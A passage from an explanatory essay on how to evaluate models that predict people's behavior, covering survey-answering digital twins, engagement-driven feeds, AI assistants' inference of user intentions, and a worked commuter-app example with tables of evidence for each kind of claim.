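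That sounds much worse than an earlier, widely cited result. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person from the transcript. The simulations matched people's survey answers 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their answers, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as people's own earlier answers. Simulations built only from demographic facts were 71% as accurate.

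The two results are less contradictory than they look, because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 80% of people answer "yes" to a question, a twin that predicts "yes" for everybody is right 80% of the time but doesn't distinguish between people. A developer who reports 80% accuracy for a twin should also report the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer, of predicting from demographics such as age, sex and education, and of repeating the person's own answer from a few weeks before. If those are 78%, 79% and 85%, the personal data have added one point to the demographic prediction, out of a possible six or so.

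Binz and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 on a larger collection of experiments, with 208,021 participants. Before each transcript, they inserted an imaginary interview giving whatever was known about the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. Across the models, this changed the fit to people's choices by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, which is practically nothing. It made little difference even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behavior.

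But the models could also read the participant's earlier choices in the same session. If older participants choose more cautiously, a few cautious choices already give the model most of the information that age would have added. The study shows that personal details add little to a record of someone's recent choices, but not how much they help when there is no such record, as is usual when a twin faces a new survey.

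Even an accurate twin only predicts answers, which are a kind of behavior. If Daniel's twin correctly predicts that he will say he wants to drive less, we still don't know whether he would give up the car.

### Engagement and what users want

Online platforms have far more behavior to learn from than psychologists do, and they predict clicks very well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why predicting clicks may not tell platforms what users want. The paper assumes a platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy but sees only what they do. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side that considers what is worth their time. If the impulsive side often decides whether to keep scrolling, time spent on the platform is a poor guide to what the reflective side values.

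As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the first three posts Maria reads each evening are worth 5 points each to her. She would rather stop there, because every further post wastes time and takes away 1 point. But after the third post and each later one, she scrolls to another on impulse with probability p. On average, she reads p/(1 − p) unwanted posts each evening.

| Chance of scrolling on | Posts read per evening | Value to Maria |
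|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 | 11 |
| 90% | 12 | 6 |
| 95% | 22 | −4 |

As a designer makes the feed harder to leave, the user's reading time triples and its value to her disappears. After the third post, the prediction "she will read another" is right 80% of the time in the first row and 95% in the last, so the predictor gets more accurate as the feed gets worse for her. In the last row, she would be better off never opening the app. If her considered side decides whether to open it, she deletes it, and a platform that had only tracked her scrolling would not have predicted this. Kleinberg and colleagues' model produces both long sessions of little value and users who suddenly quit after a steady rise in engagement.

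More engagement can be a good sign. If the platform instead found Maria three more posts she valued, and left p at 80%, she would read ten posts and get 26 points. We can't tell from the data on reading time which change helped her, because the rise from seven posts to ten looks like a smaller version of the rise to twelve.

This is a theoretical model, so it doesn't establish how many users are like Maria, but it does show that neither better prediction nor better intentions would solve the problem. The platform needs evidence from moments when her considered side is deciding, such as the time limit she sets in advance or whether she still thinks the next morning that the evening was well spent.

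### Intentions and habits in AI assistants

An AI assistant that books, buys or writes for someone has to predict that person's behavior and understand their goals. Recent tests of whether assistants understand users mostly rely on stories. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) used five such benchmarks, with questions about what characters believe, want and will do. When asked directly, GPT-5.4 averaged 73% overall but scored 49% on a benchmark that includes questions about people's goals in a household.

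The researchers then had the models work from an explicit record of what each character had seen, believed, intended and done, and reject any answer that didn't fit it. Every model they tested with this method averaged over 92%, and the best reached 96%. The gain shows that current models can often give the right answer when they are given the steps. The researchers supplied those steps, including rules such as "people learn only about changes they can observe", much as HBToM's designers had supplied its assumptions about agents.

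These stories can't show whether an assistant infers intentions or extrapolates habits, because each character appears only in a short scene, with no months of past requests to extrapolate from. Real users do have such a history, and on most days an assistant can get the right answer by extrapolating from it.

Some evidence also suggests that training a language model to be an assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people's choices. Binz and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this training. Models trained to follow instructions predicted choices worse than the originals by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and reasoning models by 0.14. In the Qwen family, the gap for models trained to follow instructions grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite what a model had learned about human biases.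 The effects are small, and predicting choices in an experiment is a different task from working out what a user wants. But an assistant that expects people to reason correctly could easily mistake a user's error for a preference.

A direct test would use a request whose purpose conflicts with the user's habit. Suppose someone has booked the cheapest flight, usually an evening one, on each of their last twenty trips. They now ask for a flight to Lisbon on Friday and mention that a funeral starts there at noon. An assistant that extrapolates from past bookings would pick the cheap evening flight, while one that uses the purpose would pick a cheap flight from those that morning or the day before. The evaluator should include matching requests in which the event starts late at night, so that an assistant can't pass by ignoring the habit whenever the user mentions an event. A clarifying question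 should count as a separate kind of response, since it is sensible when the purpose is unclear but a nuisance when the user has just stated it.

### Testing the commuter app

The same approach works for the app that predicts Daniel's route. Say he lives west of the river, and his office and his daughter's school are both east of it. Besides the old bridge, he can use a toll tunnel or a free crossing to the north that takes twenty minutes longer. To see what each test could reveal, suppose we know that he wants to get his daughter to school and then get to work, and that he pays tolls only when he is late.

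| Situation | "He takes the bridge" | "He takes the quickest route to work" | Daniel's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Bridge | Bridge | Bridge |
| Bridge closed, plenty of time | Bridge | Tunnel | Northern crossing |
| Bridge closed, running late | Bridge | Tunnel | Tunnel |
| Working at a client's office on the west side | Bridge | Stays west | Bridge, then back |
| The same, in the school holidays | Bridge | Stays west | Stays west |

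Road closures show whether the app models the bridge as a way for Daniel to reach a destination. If it predicts the bridge on a day when its data lists the bridge as closed, it has learned a habit. If it predicts the tunnel, it models at least his destination and the available routes. Daniel's dislike of paying tolls is apparent only on days when he has time to spare.

On the first morning of a bridge closure, Daniel may well drive to the bridge out of habit and have to turn around. An app that predicted this should get full credit for prediction, but it should still identify his intended destination as the office, by way of the school.

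Changing Daniel's destination tests whether the app can plan for a place he doesn't usually go, and can also reveal an aim nobody had suspected. If he is working on the west side and still crosses the bridge, the office can't be the reason. The school holidays can then help to confirm whether the school is. If he also crosses the bridge during the holidays, the evaluator has to consider other explanations, such as that he likes the bakery on the other side or drives that way out of habit.

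Any one driver encounters few closure days. If the app is right on three of four, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 30% to 95%. The developer can pool results from thousands of drivers, but they all face the same closure, so it takes several closures to show that the app handles closures in general. The developer can add cases by asking counterfactual questions, such as which way Daniel would go if the tunnel were free, and can check that prediction if the city ever drops the toll.

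A direct question may not reveal why Daniel takes the bridge. He says that it's the fastest way, which is true on an ordinary day but may not be his reason. He may never have had a reason and be offering the most sensible one he can think of. If his employer is asking, he may leave out the bakery. Whether he mentions his daughter could depend on whether he is asked about his route or his morning.

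His answer is therefore further evidence, but it isn't enough by itself to grade a model against. It is more useful when it implies a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If he cares most about speed, he should switch to the tunnel on a day when he knows roadworks have made the bridge six minutes slower than the tunnel. If he doesn't switch, the evaluator can ask about that choice, which usually gets a more specific answer ("I'm not paying four pounds for six minutes"). Asking him in the evening which way he intends to go, before habit takes over, helps to separate what he wants from what he does.

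If Daniel still says he wants to cycle but drives every day, no further data will settle whether his statements or his behavior show what he really wants. An evaluator who favors either one is making the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable, and should state that assumption.

### Matching the evidence to the use

Whether this matters depends on how the developer plans to use the app. If a city wants to know how many cars will use the bridge tomorrow, Daniel's reasons are irrelevant. Suppose 10,000 people are each 95% likely to cross, independently. About 9,500 will cross, and the number will usually be within 45 of that. The app can therefore forecast the total very well even if it never predicts which people won't cross.

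Predicting traffic from drivers' habits stops working when everyone's circumstances change together. If the city puts a toll on the bridge, the habits of 10,000 drivers become unreliable guides on the same day, and the errors no longer cancel out. Forecasting the effect of a toll requires some idea of what drivers will give up to avoid it, or data from earlier tolls. A model's high score on ordinary days is no evidence that it can make this forecast.

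| What the developer claims | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|
| It forecasts demand in normal conditions | Accuracy on later dates than the training data, compared with simple baselines such as last week's figures |
| It forecasts the effect of a new price, rule or design | Correct forecasts of several earlier changes, made without seeing the results |
| It can stand in for participants in a study | Human-like behavior when it runs without people's earlier choices, including known effects and typical errors, in studies it wasn't trained on |
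| It answers as a particular person would | A clear gain over the average answer, demographics and the person's earlier answer, reported separately for questions on which people differ |
| It recommends what users want | Users' considered judgments afterwards and their choices in advance, as well as clicks |
| It acts on a person's behalf | Success when habit and purpose conflict, a record of which actions users reversed or regretted, and evidence that it asks when it should |

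The last claim needs the most evidence because mistakes do more harm and the user may not be there to catch them. Suppose the app books parking near Daniel's office every morning. A useful booking saves him trouble worth £1, and a booking on a day when he goes elsewhere wastes £30. If the app is right on 190 days a year and wrong on 10, it is 95% accurate, but Daniel loses £110. If it recognized eight of the ten unusual days and booked nothing on them, he would gain £130 instead. Its accuracy would rise by only four points, to 99%, because the £240 improvement comes from just eight conflict trials.

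Even an app this accurate may be wrong about Daniel's aims. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in a model of a person usually lead to small errors in the inferred goal, but only where different goals lead to different behavior. That condition isn't met on an ordinary morning, when Daniel would cross the same bridge to reach the school, the office or the bakery.

Once the app starts to act, its prediction score also becomes harder to trust. If it has already paid for parking by the office, Daniel may go there on a day when he would rather have worked at home, and the prediction will still count as correct. The developer can check for this by turning off the bookings on randomly chosen days and comparing where Daniel goes with and without them. If he goes to the office noticeably less often without them, the bookings caused some of the app's correct predictions.
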